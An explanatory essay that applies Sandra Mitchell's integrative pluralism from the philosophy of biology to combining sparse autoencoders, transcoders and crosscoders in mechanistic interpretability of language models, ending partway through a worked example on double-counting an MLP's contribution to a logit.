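# Integrative pluralism and the combination of sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders

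## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training sets its billions of internal numbers automatically, and nobody, including the people who built the model, can tell from those numbers why it produced one word and not another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Much of its work since 2023 has involved breaking the activity inside a network into a long list of simpler parts. The main tools for this are sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders, and each produces a different list from the same network.

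The philosopher of science Sandra Mitchell, who writes about biology, calls her answer to this kind of situation integrative pluralism. She argues that partial models of a phenomenon can stay separate as general theory, but that scientists have to integrate them to explain a concrete case. Applying that idea to a language model requires knowing what each tool describes and leaves out, which in turn requires knowing a little about the network.

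### Inside a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers can affect one another only through this stream.

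Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens: a head takes something from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another, usually later, token. Two separate calculations go into this. One compares the tokens and produces the attention pattern, the set of weights that fixes how much the head takes from each position. The other determines what the head copies from there. After the heads comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector of the right size to add back. Leaving aside a normalization step that rescales the stream before each part, one layer does this to the stream x:

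x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last token into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next. Explaining an output usually means explaining why one token's logit was higher than the logits of alternative tokens.

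Many of the MLP's neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to study individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its text than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, so a network that stores thousands of properties there must let their directions overlap. Reading out one property then also picks up some of the others.

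Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this interference. It does little damage when few of the properties are present at once. In the smallest case, two properties share one dimension, say with one pointing up the axis and the other down. No linear readout can recover more than half the variance of either, but a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, provided each is rare.

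Superposition may not fully explain why individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues trained networks whose neurons fired so sparsely that superposition disappeared, but individual neurons still did so. They concluded that it was more promising to train an ordinary network and then decompose its activity.

### What a site represents: sparse autoencoders

If the stored directions overlap but only a few are active at once, one can try to recover them by searching for a long list of directions such that every activation vector is roughly the sum of a few of them. Such a list is a dictionary, and each entry in it is a feature: a direction, together with an activation on every token that measures how strongly the direction is present. (Some papers prefer the word "latent", because "feature" suggests something that the network itself contains.)

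A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns a dictionary for one site in the network, for example the residual stream after the fifth layer. It takes in the activation vector x at that site and has to reproduce the same vector by way of the feature activations f:

f = ReLU(Ex + b),  x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector f is usually many times longer than x. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction the feature writes to. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second term adds up the activations, which penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

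This penalty also rewards the SAE for making the activations it uses too small. Many later SAEs therefore penalize only the number of active features. They replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

Two papers from the autumn of 2023 established the method for language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two small models with 70 and 410 million parameters. One of their features fires only on apostrophes, though not on all of them, and other features in the same dictionary cover the ones in "we'll" and "don't". When they removed the feature from the stream, the logit that fell most was the one for "s", the letter that follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. Their features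 scored higher than neurons and older statistical decompositions on an automated measure of how well a verbal description predicts when a feature fires. The advantage shrank with depth, and little of it remained in the last layer.

Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and used them to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They analyzed a dictionary with 4,096 features in detail. They left open whether the network is in some sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The question is still open, and it matters here because two convenient descriptions can differ without either being wrong.

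So an SAE describes, imperfectly, what the network represents at one site on one token. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The features an SAE learns also depend on the text used to train it. SAEs trained on chats have a good feature for refusing a harmful request, which SAEs trained on general web text tend to lack.

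Even a perfect SAE would not show how the network computed the features it lists. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. Suppose one SAE is trained before an MLP and another after it, and an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP helps activate a feature after it. A researcher cannot tell from the two SAEs whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature stays off in some sentences where the Polish-surname feature fires. The MLP has thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with every input. A researcher can measure it on one sentence at a time, or average over many sentences, which hides how it differs between them.

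### What an MLP computes: transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues get around the neurons by replacing them. A transcoder takes in the vector x that enters an MLP and predicts the vector that comes out:

f = ReLU(Ex + b),  ŷ = Df + c

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

On paper the only change from an SAE is the target of the reconstruction. But the change turns the dictionary into a stand-in for the MLP, much wider than the original and with few units active at a time. Each feature now has a row of E that determines which inputs switch it on and a column of D that determines what it contributes to the output. Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever one feature writes arrives unaltered at later layers. The direct contribution of feature i in one layer to feature j in a later layer, on the same token, is therefore

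fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the output direction of the earlier feature and eⱼ the input direction of the later one. The activation fᵢ depends on the sentence. The dot product does not. Anyone can compute it from the weights alone, and it holds for Polish surnames, English surnames and sentences nobody has tried yet.

To test whether such weights are informative, the researchers picked a random feature in GPT2-small, an early 12-layer model, and tried to work out what it responds to without reading any of the text that activates it. They traced its inputs backward and found features for semicolons at the current token and features for years, surnames and an opening parenthesis at earlier tokens. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside academic citations. When they then looked at the text, they found semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

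The dot products describe the transcoder, though, and apply to the original network only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP well. Shi and colleagues point out that the method does not carry an estimate of this error over into the attributions. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders as good as SAEs or better on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, though they had tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used the same one for both. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied a large release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports by contrast that, at equal sparsity, inserting a transcoder damaged the model's predictions more than inserting an SAE trained on the MLP's output. It lists Gemma's different type of MLP and implementation errors among the possible reasons. The training recipe seems to matter about as much as the choice between the two tools.

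A transcoder replaces only the MLP, so it does not model attention. The method of Dunefsky and colleagues can follow a contribution through an attention head from one token to another, but it takes the attention pattern as given. For example, it can trace how a surname earlier in the sentence helped to activate the citation feature, but it cannot explain why the head attended to the surname.

### What persists and what differs: crosscoders

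Both tools so far work on one layer at a time, which creates a lot of duplication. Once a layer has written something into the residual stream, it tends to stay there, so a separate SAE on each layer will find it repeatedly. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give a hypothetical example in which two features are present across five layers. In the third layer, the network begins to combine them into a new feature, which also persists. Per-layer SAEs would list thirteen features, connected mostly by links from each feature to its own copy one layer up, whereas a better description would list only three.

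A crosscoder aims at that description by giving each feature a single activation for all the layers it covers. With aˡ for the activation vector at layer l:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Eˡaˡ + b),  âˡ = Dˡf + cˡ

loss = Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖Dᵢˡ‖

The crosscoder reads every layer at once and reconstructs every layer from the same feature activations f. Each feature has its own output direction Dᵢˡ at each layer, and the penalty on its activation grows with the total length of these directions. Two layers share a feature if it activates on the same tokens in both, even if its direction differs between them. In an 18-layer model, most features peaked in strength at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, while their directions changed considerably across layers. The crosscoder had a lower loss than a set of per-layer SAEs with the same total number of features, but needed about twice the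 computation to train to the same loss.

A crosscoder can also be trained on layers from different networks. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The features fell into three clear groups: a large group shared by both models, and between four and five thousand features exclusive to each. Some of the exclusive features made immediate sense, but most did not. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features tend to fire often and for unrelated reasons, which makes them hard to interpret. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots of one model taken during its training, to follow features as they emerge. Crosscoders can therefore be used to identify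 what stays the same across layers and what differs between models.

A drawback of crosscoders is that they hide which layer computed a feature. In the basic version, a feature's activation pools evidence from all layers, including later ones, so it does not show where the feature arose. The lengths of the output directions show where the feature is strong, but even these are ambiguous. If a feature grows over three layers, the three may have computed it jointly, or the first may have produced it and the next two amplified it. Lindsey and colleagues say that telling these apart would take an analysis of the circuit.

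Some variants restrict which layers a feature can read from. In a "weakly causal" crosscoder, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones. The cross-layer transcoder applies the same restriction to predicting MLP outputs. This prevents features from using late layers to reconstruct early ones. It also lets a researcher trace an effect in layer 10 directly to a cause in layer 1, skipping the layers between, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal account probably differs from the network's own. They see the move from neurons to SAEs and transcoders, and then to crosscoders, as a series of steps away from the literal model, though they think these steps may well be worth taking.

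### Three dictionaries for one model

For some years researchers mostly had to pick one kind of dictionary, because training them is expensive and few existed for any given model. The first Gemma Scope release consisted almost entirely of SAEs, with a single set of transcoders for the smallest model. That has changed. On December 19, 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released a successor for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The technical paper, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), *Gemma Scope 2*, lists for all five sizes:

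- SAEs on every layer, at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP;
- transcoders on every layer, with and without an extra linear path from input to output that takes over the part of the MLP's work that needs no features;
- weakly causal crosscoders that cover four layers of the residual stream, spaced between a quarter and 85 percent of the way through the model.

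The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders. The crosscoders compare layers rather than models, so the suite has no equivalent of the comparison between Claude and its base model. According to the paper's table, every dictionary has a fine-tuned version for the instruction-tuned (chat) models, but the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* mentions crosscoders only for the base models.

A researcher studying layer 17 of the 1-billion-parameter model can therefore load SAEs for three sites, a transcoder and a crosscoder that includes this layer, most of them in several sizes. The SAE on the MLP output and the transcoder overlap because both are trained to reconstruct the MLP's output. The SAE does this from the output itself and the transcoder from the MLP's input, but nothing in their training makes their features match.

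The crosscoders, on the other hand, are not independent of the SAEs. To save computation, McDougall and colleagues started each crosscoder from SAE features they had already trained, skipping later-layer features that closely resembled one chosen from an earlier layer. The directions were still fairly close to their starting points at the end of training. Finding the same feature in an SAE and a crosscoder from this suite is therefore weaker confirmation than finding it in two dictionaries trained separately.

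Adding more dictionaries also does not explain a network's mechanisms without further analysis. Sharkey and colleagues object that this whole family of methods decomposes the activations going into and coming out of the mechanisms, while the mechanisms themselves are in the weights.

One of the prompts that Cunningham and colleagues used shows what the three methods leave unexplained. It reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and the right continuation is "Bob". SAEs on each layer might identify a feature for the name Bob at the final token, along with hundreds of others. Transcoders might show how the MLPs turned some of these features into a higher logit for "Bob", and a crosscoder might reveal that the Bob features in ten different layers are really one. However, attention heads have to carry the name from the first sentence to the end of the second, and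 none of the three methods accounts for where those heads attend. All of the descriptions could be accurate and still not explain why the model wrote "Bob" and not "Alice".

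## Integrative pluralism in the philosophy of biology

Biologists have also had several explanations for the division of labor in insect colonies for decades. The bees in a hive divide up cleaning, brood care, comb building, guarding and foraging. Younger workers mostly work inside the nest and older ones outside, and workers change jobs as the colony's needs change. Mitchell (2003), in *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism*, lists the explanations. Some appeal to natural selection acting on colonies, individuals or genes. Others appeal to a hormone that regulates workers' behavior, or to the growth of specialized bodies. Still others are models of self-organization, in which the pattern arises from the interactions of many insects without any plan.

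Mitchell and the entomologist Robert Page built models of this last type, in which each bee takes up a task once some stimulus passes that bee's own threshold. If the stimulus were heat in the nest, for instance, the most sensitive bees would start fanning first and cool the nest, so the others would not need to start. A stable division of labor can result even though no bee has information about the colony as a whole.

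This variety of explanations seems to depend more on how complex the subject is than on how young the science is. The historian Thomas Kuhn attributed such variety to a science's youth in other cases, but Mitchell argues that many sciences never lose it as they age. There are fewer rival models of chemical bonding than of insect colonies, and more of human social behavior than of either. Mitchell calls organisms and colonies complex because they have many parts in a non-random arrangement, they develop through feedback and other nonlinear processes, and evolution has found many different solutions to similar problems.

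### Why models of different causes can coexist

Mitchell's argument starts from the way scientists model causes. A model of one cause describes what that cause would do if nothing else interfered. Philosophers call this proviso a ceteris paribus clause, from the Latin for "other things being equal". A model of how genes affect foraging might set aside hormones, weather and food stores. Such a model is false of almost every real hive if the proviso is left out. Adding the proviso may make the model true, but it then directly describes few real hives or none.

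Mitchell defends this simplification in *Why integrative pluralism?* (2004), an article adapted from the book. Simplification keeps the mathematics manageable, makes a model easier to test, and can lead to unexpected results. A full-scale map of a town would be as useless for finding city hall as one that showed the town as a single point.

Models of different causes therefore do not contradict each other as models. The genetic model contains no account of what hormones do, only the assumption that they do not interfere. A hormone model contains the corresponding assumption about genes. The two models describe different idealized situations, so a biologist can accept both.

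Explanations based on these models can conflict when biologists apply them to a real colony. Suppose that most of a hive's foragers die and unusually young bees take their place. One biologist attributes the whole change to hormones, and another attributes it all to a stronger stimulus passing more bees' thresholds. These explanations cannot both be right, although the models behind them are compatible. In the actual hive, both causes may be present, and one may affect the other. Mitchell concludes that to explain a particular event, biologists have to integrate the models into a description of the causes and conditions that produced it.

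Biologists can therefore keep a plurality of general theories and integrate them when explaining concrete cases. Dietrich and Mitchell (2006) make a similar argument about evolutionary theory as a whole in *Integration without unification*. The study of molecular evolution had broken up the unified theory that biologists built in the twentieth century, but in their view biologists could still integrate explanations without restoring that unity.

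Mitchell grants that a single process may sometimes completely determine an event, in which case one model would be enough. She thinks this is unlikely for complex systems, but whether it is true of a particular hive is an empirical question.

### Honeybees and ants

Mitchell doubts that a general theory of division of labor in social insects, built by joining the partial models once and for all, would be very robust, because honeybees and ants differ genetically. Ants divide their work much as bees do, and an individual ant's tasks also vary with its age, with learning, and with conditions inside and outside the nest. But a honeybee queen mates with many males, which makes her workers genetically diverse, while the workers in most ant colonies differ very little. One of the self-organization models derives the division of labor from this diversity, since bees with different genes have different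 thresholds and so take up different tasks. This model often fails to apply to ants, so what looks like the same behavior needs a different set of partial models.

Even this contrast has exceptions. Mitchell cites work by Boomsma and colleagues (1999), who found nearly as much genetic diversity in one species of leaf-cutter ant as in honeybees. A biologist therefore has to look at the colonies to learn which models the explanation will need, because knowing that an insect is an ant is not enough.

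Mitchell limits her pluralism, however, by allowing only one "true" integrated explanation for each case, such as one for honeybees and another for leaf-cutting ants. A honeybee colony has one actual arrangement of causes, so two integrated explanations that disagree about it compete, and at most one is correct.

The claim is complicated, partly because it is unclear how large a "case" is. Here a case is a species, but elsewhere in the article it is a single event or lake. If ants and bees need different explanations because their colonies differ in genetic makeup, two hives of the same species might also need different explanations.

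Mitchell's (2023) restatement, *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, also makes the word "true" harder to take literally. It holds that every useful representation leaves things out. A complete one would be something like a duplicate of its subject, and a scientist would learn little more from it than from the subject itself. An integrated explanation must then be partial as well, and several could be accurate while including different details. The article compares this to seeing an evening primrose, which correctly looks uniformly yellow to people and white-edged with a dark center to bees, whose eyes detect ultraviolet light. The most defensible reading is probably that integrated explanations of one case may differ in what they include but may not contradict each other about what caused what.

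### Three positions Mitchell rejects

A reductionist would say that integration is unnecessary because everything consists of matter, so a complete account of the matter in a hive would also explain the bees. The philosopher John Dupré presents a version of this argument in order to reject it. When someone types the letter "b", an electron in the typing finger has to move. If earlier physical events were enough to move it, the typist's intention seems to contribute nothing, and the same goes for every other cause above the level of physics. Dupré answers that reduction fails in so many parts of biology and psychology that physical events cannot be the complete causes.

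Mitchell finds this answer too weak, because failures in practice do not show that reduction is impossible in principle. She is willing to accept that physical events have complete physical causes, but denies that any theory in physics represents all of them. The local circumstances of an event are always part of its cause, and a general theory does not include them. Mitchell later describes the reductionist's mistake as confusing physicalism, the view that everything is physical, with "physics-ism", the view that physics can describe everything.

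Protein folding shows that partial models can be impossible to translate into one another. According to Mitchell, physicists model the thermodynamics of a folding protein and treat the water around it as homogeneous. Chemists model the water more realistically, accounting for the parts of the protein that attract or repel it, but they leave out the other molecules in the cell. Biologists include those molecules, such as the chaperones that interact with proteins as they fold. Each model omits something that another describes, so a researcher cannot derive the other two from any one of them.

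This part of the argument fits a language model less well than it fits a cell. The model's weights and the arithmetic that uses them are a complete low-level account of how it gets from a prompt to an output, with no local circumstance missing. Mitchell does not discuss such a case, but the remark about duplicates applies directly, since a copy of the weights is a duplicate of the model.

The biologist Paul Sherman divided biological questions into four levels of analysis: how a behavior originated in evolution, what it now contributes to survival and reproduction, how it develops in an individual, and what mechanism produces it. On this view, explanations compete only with others at the same level, so biologists can keep explanations at different levels without having to connect them. Someone who studies hormones in bees and someone who studies the evolution of colonies are answering different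 questions, and neither needs the other's results.

Mitchell agrees that these are different questions but denies that their answers are independent. Processes at one level can affect processes at another, so a biologist who studies only one level may fail to answer even questions about that level. Brigandt, in *Integration in Biology*, explains how this applies to the insects. Models of self-organization describe which colony patterns can develop, and natural selection can act only on patterns that do develop. An evolutionary biologist who ignored this might try to explain a pattern's absence by its disadvantages when no colony could have produced it.

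The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, at the opposite extreme from reduction, argued that science has no foundational standards of justification and that any method is as good as any other. Some sociologists of science come close to this when they treat acceptance by a group of scientists as the only test of a claim. Mitchell (2003), in *Pluralism or Disunity*, finds even Dupré's milder pluralism too unrestrained. She objects to keeping every theory that a community produces, even when the theories are inconsistent with each other. Her own pluralism allows any number of models, but requires explanations of the same concrete case, such as a particular hive, to be consistent because they describe the same thing.

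### Three kinds of integration

How scientists should integrate their models depends on how the causes combine. Mitchell distinguishes three kinds of integration, which she presents as working hypotheses from her studies of interdisciplinary research.

**Mechanical rules** work for causes that act independently and whose effects add up. A charged particle near the Earth is subject to gravity and to electromagnetic forces, each with its own theory, and the total force on it is a vector sum:

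F = F(gravity) + F(electromagnetic)

Neither theory needs any change. For two causes A and B in general, one can write

effect of A and B together = effect of A alone + effect of B alone + interaction

and a mechanical rule of this additive sort is available when the interaction is zero. Mitchell adds that the causes should act on the same things over comparable periods of time. The geneticist Sewall Wright tried to combine mutation and natural selection in this way, as two influences on how common a gene is in a population.

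Such rules fail for slime molds. While food is plentiful, a slime mold lives as separate amoebas that feed on bacteria and divide. When food runs short, a chemical signal stops the division, and tens of thousands of amoebas gather into one body, which grows a stalk and releases spores. Nobody could predict the stalk by adding up the behavior of solitary amoebas, because it depends almost entirely on how they interact.

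**Local theoretical unification** means building one model that covers several features of a complex process jointly, within a limited scope. For example, in "top-down" theories of food web regulation, predators control the numbers of the species below them, and in "bottom-up" theories, the supply of resources controls the numbers of the species above. Leibold and colleagues (1997) concluded that both had empirical support and proposed a single model that includes both influences. Unlike a mechanical rule, this approach puts the two influences in the same model from the start, so the model can represent how they affect each other.

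Leibold and colleagues were unsure of their model's scope. It might represent only one subsystem of a larger food web, which Mitchell counts as local unification. Or it might predict the total behavior of many subsystems operating side by side in a roughly additive way, which she considers closer to a mechanical rule. The equations would be the same in both cases, so the kind of integration a model achieves depends partly on what it turns out to describe, which a researcher may not know in advance.

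**Explanatory concrete integration** is for cases in which even a modest unified theory is out of reach. Mitchell's example is a project to model Lake Erie. Its aim was to work out how zebra mussels (an invasive species), falling phosphorus levels, toxic pollution and fishing together affect the fish in the lake. The model includes:

- silica, ammonia, nitrate and several measures of phosphorus;
- five groups of plant plankton and nine of animal plankton;
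- zebra mussels and four other groups of bottom-dwelling animals;
- eleven groups of fish that eat plankton and six that eat other fish;
- sunlight, which varies with the season and the location.

The modelers could not simplify this by using averages for the whole lake. Plankton respond to light, temperature and nutrients in nonlinear ways, so their average response across the lake differs from their response to average conditions. If a species grows only in bright water, a lake that is half bright and half dark will contain some of it, while a uniformly dim lake with the same average light may contain none. The model therefore needs local detail, which ties it to Lake Erie. Mitchell likewise argues that much of what is true in a concrete model of Clear Lake will probably not apply directly to a neighboring lake.

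This is why Mitchell claims that integration follows no algorithm. In physics one rule for adding forces covers every case, but biological causes often change each other. The genetic makeup of a population limits what natural selection can act on, for example, and selection in turn changes the genetic makeup. Mitchell expects methods for such cases to be piecemeal and local. Vector addition is an algorithm, so the claim must be that no single procedure works across cases or determines which kind of integration a new case needs. A few examples make this plausible but don't prove it. Everything Mitchell says about Lake Erie is compatible with a general method for some large class of systems.

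The 2023 article makes a slightly different distinction, between combining models and integrating them. Mitchell says that scientists can simply combine two models if the features that one leaves out and the other includes are causally independent, divide into distinct sub-features, or are neatly nested as parts within wholes. This produces what she calls "islands of local unification". If none of these conditions holds, scientists have to integrate the models. One strategy she describes is joint refinement, which fits a single model to data from two methods so that the data from each can reveal errors in the other.

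### What the view leaves open

In her review of Mitchell's *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism*, the philosopher of biology Anya Plutynski finds the project worthwhile but much of it underspecified. She asks what distinguishes integrative pluralism from "a very cautious endorsement" of unification. One can believe in local unifications without believing that all of science will become one theory, and Plutynski thinks Mitchell conflates the two beliefs. She also doubts that anyone ever held the simple reductionism that Mitchell attacks, since even supporters of reductionism expected to need complicated principles to connect one science to another.

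Plutynski seems to be at least half right about unification. Mitchell now says explicitly that integrative pluralism does not oppose unification or reduction as methods, only the belief that either is the only right one. "Cautious unification" is a good description of the food-web model. It does not fit the Lake Erie model, which uses a great many partial descriptions to cover one lake, because philosophers who make unification the goal of science, such as Philip Kitcher, want to explain as many phenomena as possible with as few patterns of explanation as possible.

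Plutynski also asks when idealization goes too far. Mitchell warns against mistaking simple models for the world, but she holds that all models are partial, and her own work with Page uses a highly idealized computer simulation. Presumably, how much a scientist may leave out depends on the purpose, but the book does not settle which purposes justify which omissions.

An example of Mitchell's, which Deulofeu and Suárez (2023), in *Pluralism and Complexity Without Integration?*, retell, gives part of an answer. To rid a population of malaria it may be enough to drain the swamps where the mosquitoes live, and nobody doing this has to know how the sickle-cell gene affects infection. Someone whose goal depends on every one of a set of interacting causes has to represent them all. This helps when the goal is practical and success is easy to recognize. It helps less when the goal is to understand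 something, because then it is unclear what would count as having included enough. (Deulofeu and Suárez themselves argue that for some complex systems integration is either impossible or undesirable.)

Plutynski also asks in the review what counts as "organization", which is central to Mitchell's notion of a complex system. For example, is the regular grid of cells in a piece of cork organization, and if so, how could one compare it with the organization of an insect colony? Without an answer, it is hard to say which systems are complex enough to need integration.

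Twenty years later, Plutynski is more sympathetic. *Sometimes You Ride the Pegasus, Sometimes You Take the Road* credits Mitchell with leading philosophers away from "false idols" such as universal laws of biology. One of its examples of integrative research is about cancer treatment. If each cell division carries some chance of a mutation that makes the cell resistant to a drug, larger tumors will contain more resistant cells, so treatment should fail sooner in patients with larger tumors. But this example applies one evolutionary model to medicine, whereas Mitchell's main examples combine several models to explain one case. Plutynski is a careful reader, so this broad use of "integrative" suggests that the original complaint about underspecification still has some force.

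Other philosophers have since distinguished kinds of integration. Brigandt separates the integration of data, methods and explanations, and notes that one project may involve all three. Mitchell's argument from idealized models is about integrating explanations, while joint refinement starts with data from different experiments.

### From insect colonies to neural networks

Mitchell's pluralism has reached interpretability research through *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the University of Copenhagen by a group of philosophers and computer scientists. Williams and colleagues argue that philosophers have already developed useful tools for three open problems in the field. One is how to decompose a network into parts. Sharkey and colleagues had described the aim as carving networks "at their joints", a metaphor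 that goes back to Plato. Williams and colleagues object that the metaphor assumes a "One True Decomposition", a natural set of parts that exists regardless of what a researcher wants to explain.

Williams and colleagues argue against this assumption mostly by pointing out that biologists study living systems at many levels, including ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and often find mechanisms nested within mechanisms. A neuroscientist may treat the firing of a neuron as a single step in one explanation and then explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither explanation is more correct than the other. Williams and colleagues conclude that decompositions are tools, and that researchers should judge them by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. For example, a decomposition that helps to control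 a model's outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception.

Williams and colleagues cite Mitchell's 2023 article in one sentence, for the view that understanding often requires scientists to integrate several models that do not reduce to one another, which they call "explanatory pluralism". As a sign that the field is moving in this direction, they mention causal abstraction, a formal framework for relating high-level and low-level descriptions of a network. They do not discuss the different kinds of integration or how to integrate the results of particular tools.

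The picture of nested levels does not fill this gap for sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders. An SAE on an MLP's output and a transcoder for the same MLP overlap, but neither describes a mechanism inside the other, so on Mitchell's criteria a researcher cannot assume that the two can simply be combined.

The emphasis on different aims also fits awkwardly with Mitchell's argument. If each decomposition has its own purpose, researchers can use one for control and another for detecting deception and never connect the two. That would be close to Sherman's position that different questions have separate answers. Mitchell explicitly defends a plurality of models of contributing causes, not a plurality of questions. She demands integration when several models bear on a single question, such as why a language model outputs "Bob" after a prompt about Alice, Bob and a snack.

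## What an integrated explanation of one behavior must do

Mitchell demands integration but gives no checklist for judging whether anyone has achieved it. Mitchell describes the challenge as saying how several well-confirmed theories that do not reduce to one another can together give more understanding than any of them alone. For the prompt about Alice, Bob and a snack, this means saying what a researcher with an SAE, a transcoder and a crosscoder must do for the three descriptions to count as one explanation of the answer "Bob".

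Different explanations of the same model may not fit together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two research groups that analyzed the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but proposed contradictory mechanisms.

### The problem decides what to integrate

How much a researcher has to integrate depends on the question. Brigandt argues this in *Beyond Reduction and Pluralism* with the example of evolutionary novelties, structures such as feathers or the vertebrate jaw that have no counterpart in the ancestral species. Natural selection can explain why feathers spread once some animals had them, but biologists need developmental biology to explain how animals that grew scales came to grow feathers. They also need fossils and family trees to establish when the change happened and what came before it, although these describe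 the change without explaining it.

Someone who asks why one feather color became more common in a population may need only genetics and natural selection. Neither set of fields is more fundamental in general. Brigandt takes from the philosopher Alan Love the idea that a scientific problem comes with criteria of adequacy, or standards for what a satisfactory answer must include. These criteria determine which fields have to contribute and which will do most of the explaining. Brigandt recommends that scientists seek as much unity as they need to solve the problem, whereas Kitcher had recommended finding as much as they can.

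This partly answers Plutynski's question about how much a model may leave out. It also implies that integration has no value of its own. The philosopher Charles Pence objects that scientists often pursue integration as an aim in itself, or at least cite it as a reason to accept an explanation. Brigandt replies that citing integration as a reason does not show why scientists value it, and they may value it because it helps with some further problem. His reply seems right at least for dictionaries, since linking ten thousand features from two dictionaries achieves little unless the links help answer a question that the separate lists left open.

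Many questions about the Alice-and-Bob prompt don't require integration. A transcoder is enough to find which features of one MLP raised the logit for "Bob", and an SAE is enough to check whether the residual stream at the final token represents the name. But no single dictionary can explain why the model wrote "Bob" and not "Alice".

### Six requirements

The following requirements are this reference's own reading of Mitchell, applied to dictionaries. An integrated explanation of a model's behavior should:

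1. fix one behavior, meaning one prompt and one output;
2. measure all contributions in one unit;
3. count each causal path once;
4. say where causes interact and therefore do not add;
5. state how much remains unexplained;
6. predict the result of some intervention that neither partial model predicts alone.

An integrated explanation must fix the behavior it explains because, on Mitchell's account, models conflict only when someone applies them to the same concrete case. This means specifying the quantity to be explained as well as the prompt. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features affect one another on one prompt. Each graph explains a single number, usually the logit of the next token. The paper also builds graphs to explain how strongly the residual stream at one token points in the direction of some concept. Two graphs of the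 same prompt can therefore explain different things. Even the logit for "Bob" and its lead over the logit for "Alice" are different targets, since a feature that raises both logits equally contributes to the logit for "Bob" but not to its lead.

Comparing how much two causes contribute to an effect requires a common unit. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, the philosopher Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because both contributions are accelerations. Feature activations are not comparable in this way. Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, rescaled each layer's activations separately before training their crosscoder, so a feature activation of 7 in that crosscoder and one of 3 in an SAE are in different units. Multiplying each feature activation by the effect of the feature's output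 direction on the logit, after undoing any rescaling, puts both contributions in logits.

The next three requirements follow from Mitchell's demand that an explanation describe a behavior's actual causes. An explanation that lists a path twice, or treats interacting causes as independent, describes a network other than the one being studied. Even an integrated explanation is partial, so its users need to know how much it omits.

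Finally, an integrated explanation should make a new prediction, because models should give more understanding together than apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation of a network must make testable predictions, and they give particular credit when it succeeds on data that wasn't available when it was formed. If combining two dictionaries yields no new prediction, it is hard to say what understanding the combination has added.

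### Counting one MLP twice

An invented example shows how easily a combination can go wrong. It uses one middle-layer MLP at the final token of the Alice-and-Bob prompt. The residual stream just before this MLP contributes 2.0 to the logit for "Bob", and the MLP adds 3.0, for a total of 5.0. These numbers cover only the direct path, meaning what would reach the final matrix if no later layer changed the stream.

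A transcoder splits the MLP's contribution into two features and an error, which is the part of the MLP's output that it failed to reconstruct:

3.0 = 1.8 (T1) + 0.9 (T2) + 0.3 (transcoder error)

An SAE trained on the stream just after the MLP splits the whole sum:

5.0 = 4.1 (S1) + 0.6 (S2) + 0.3 (SAE error)

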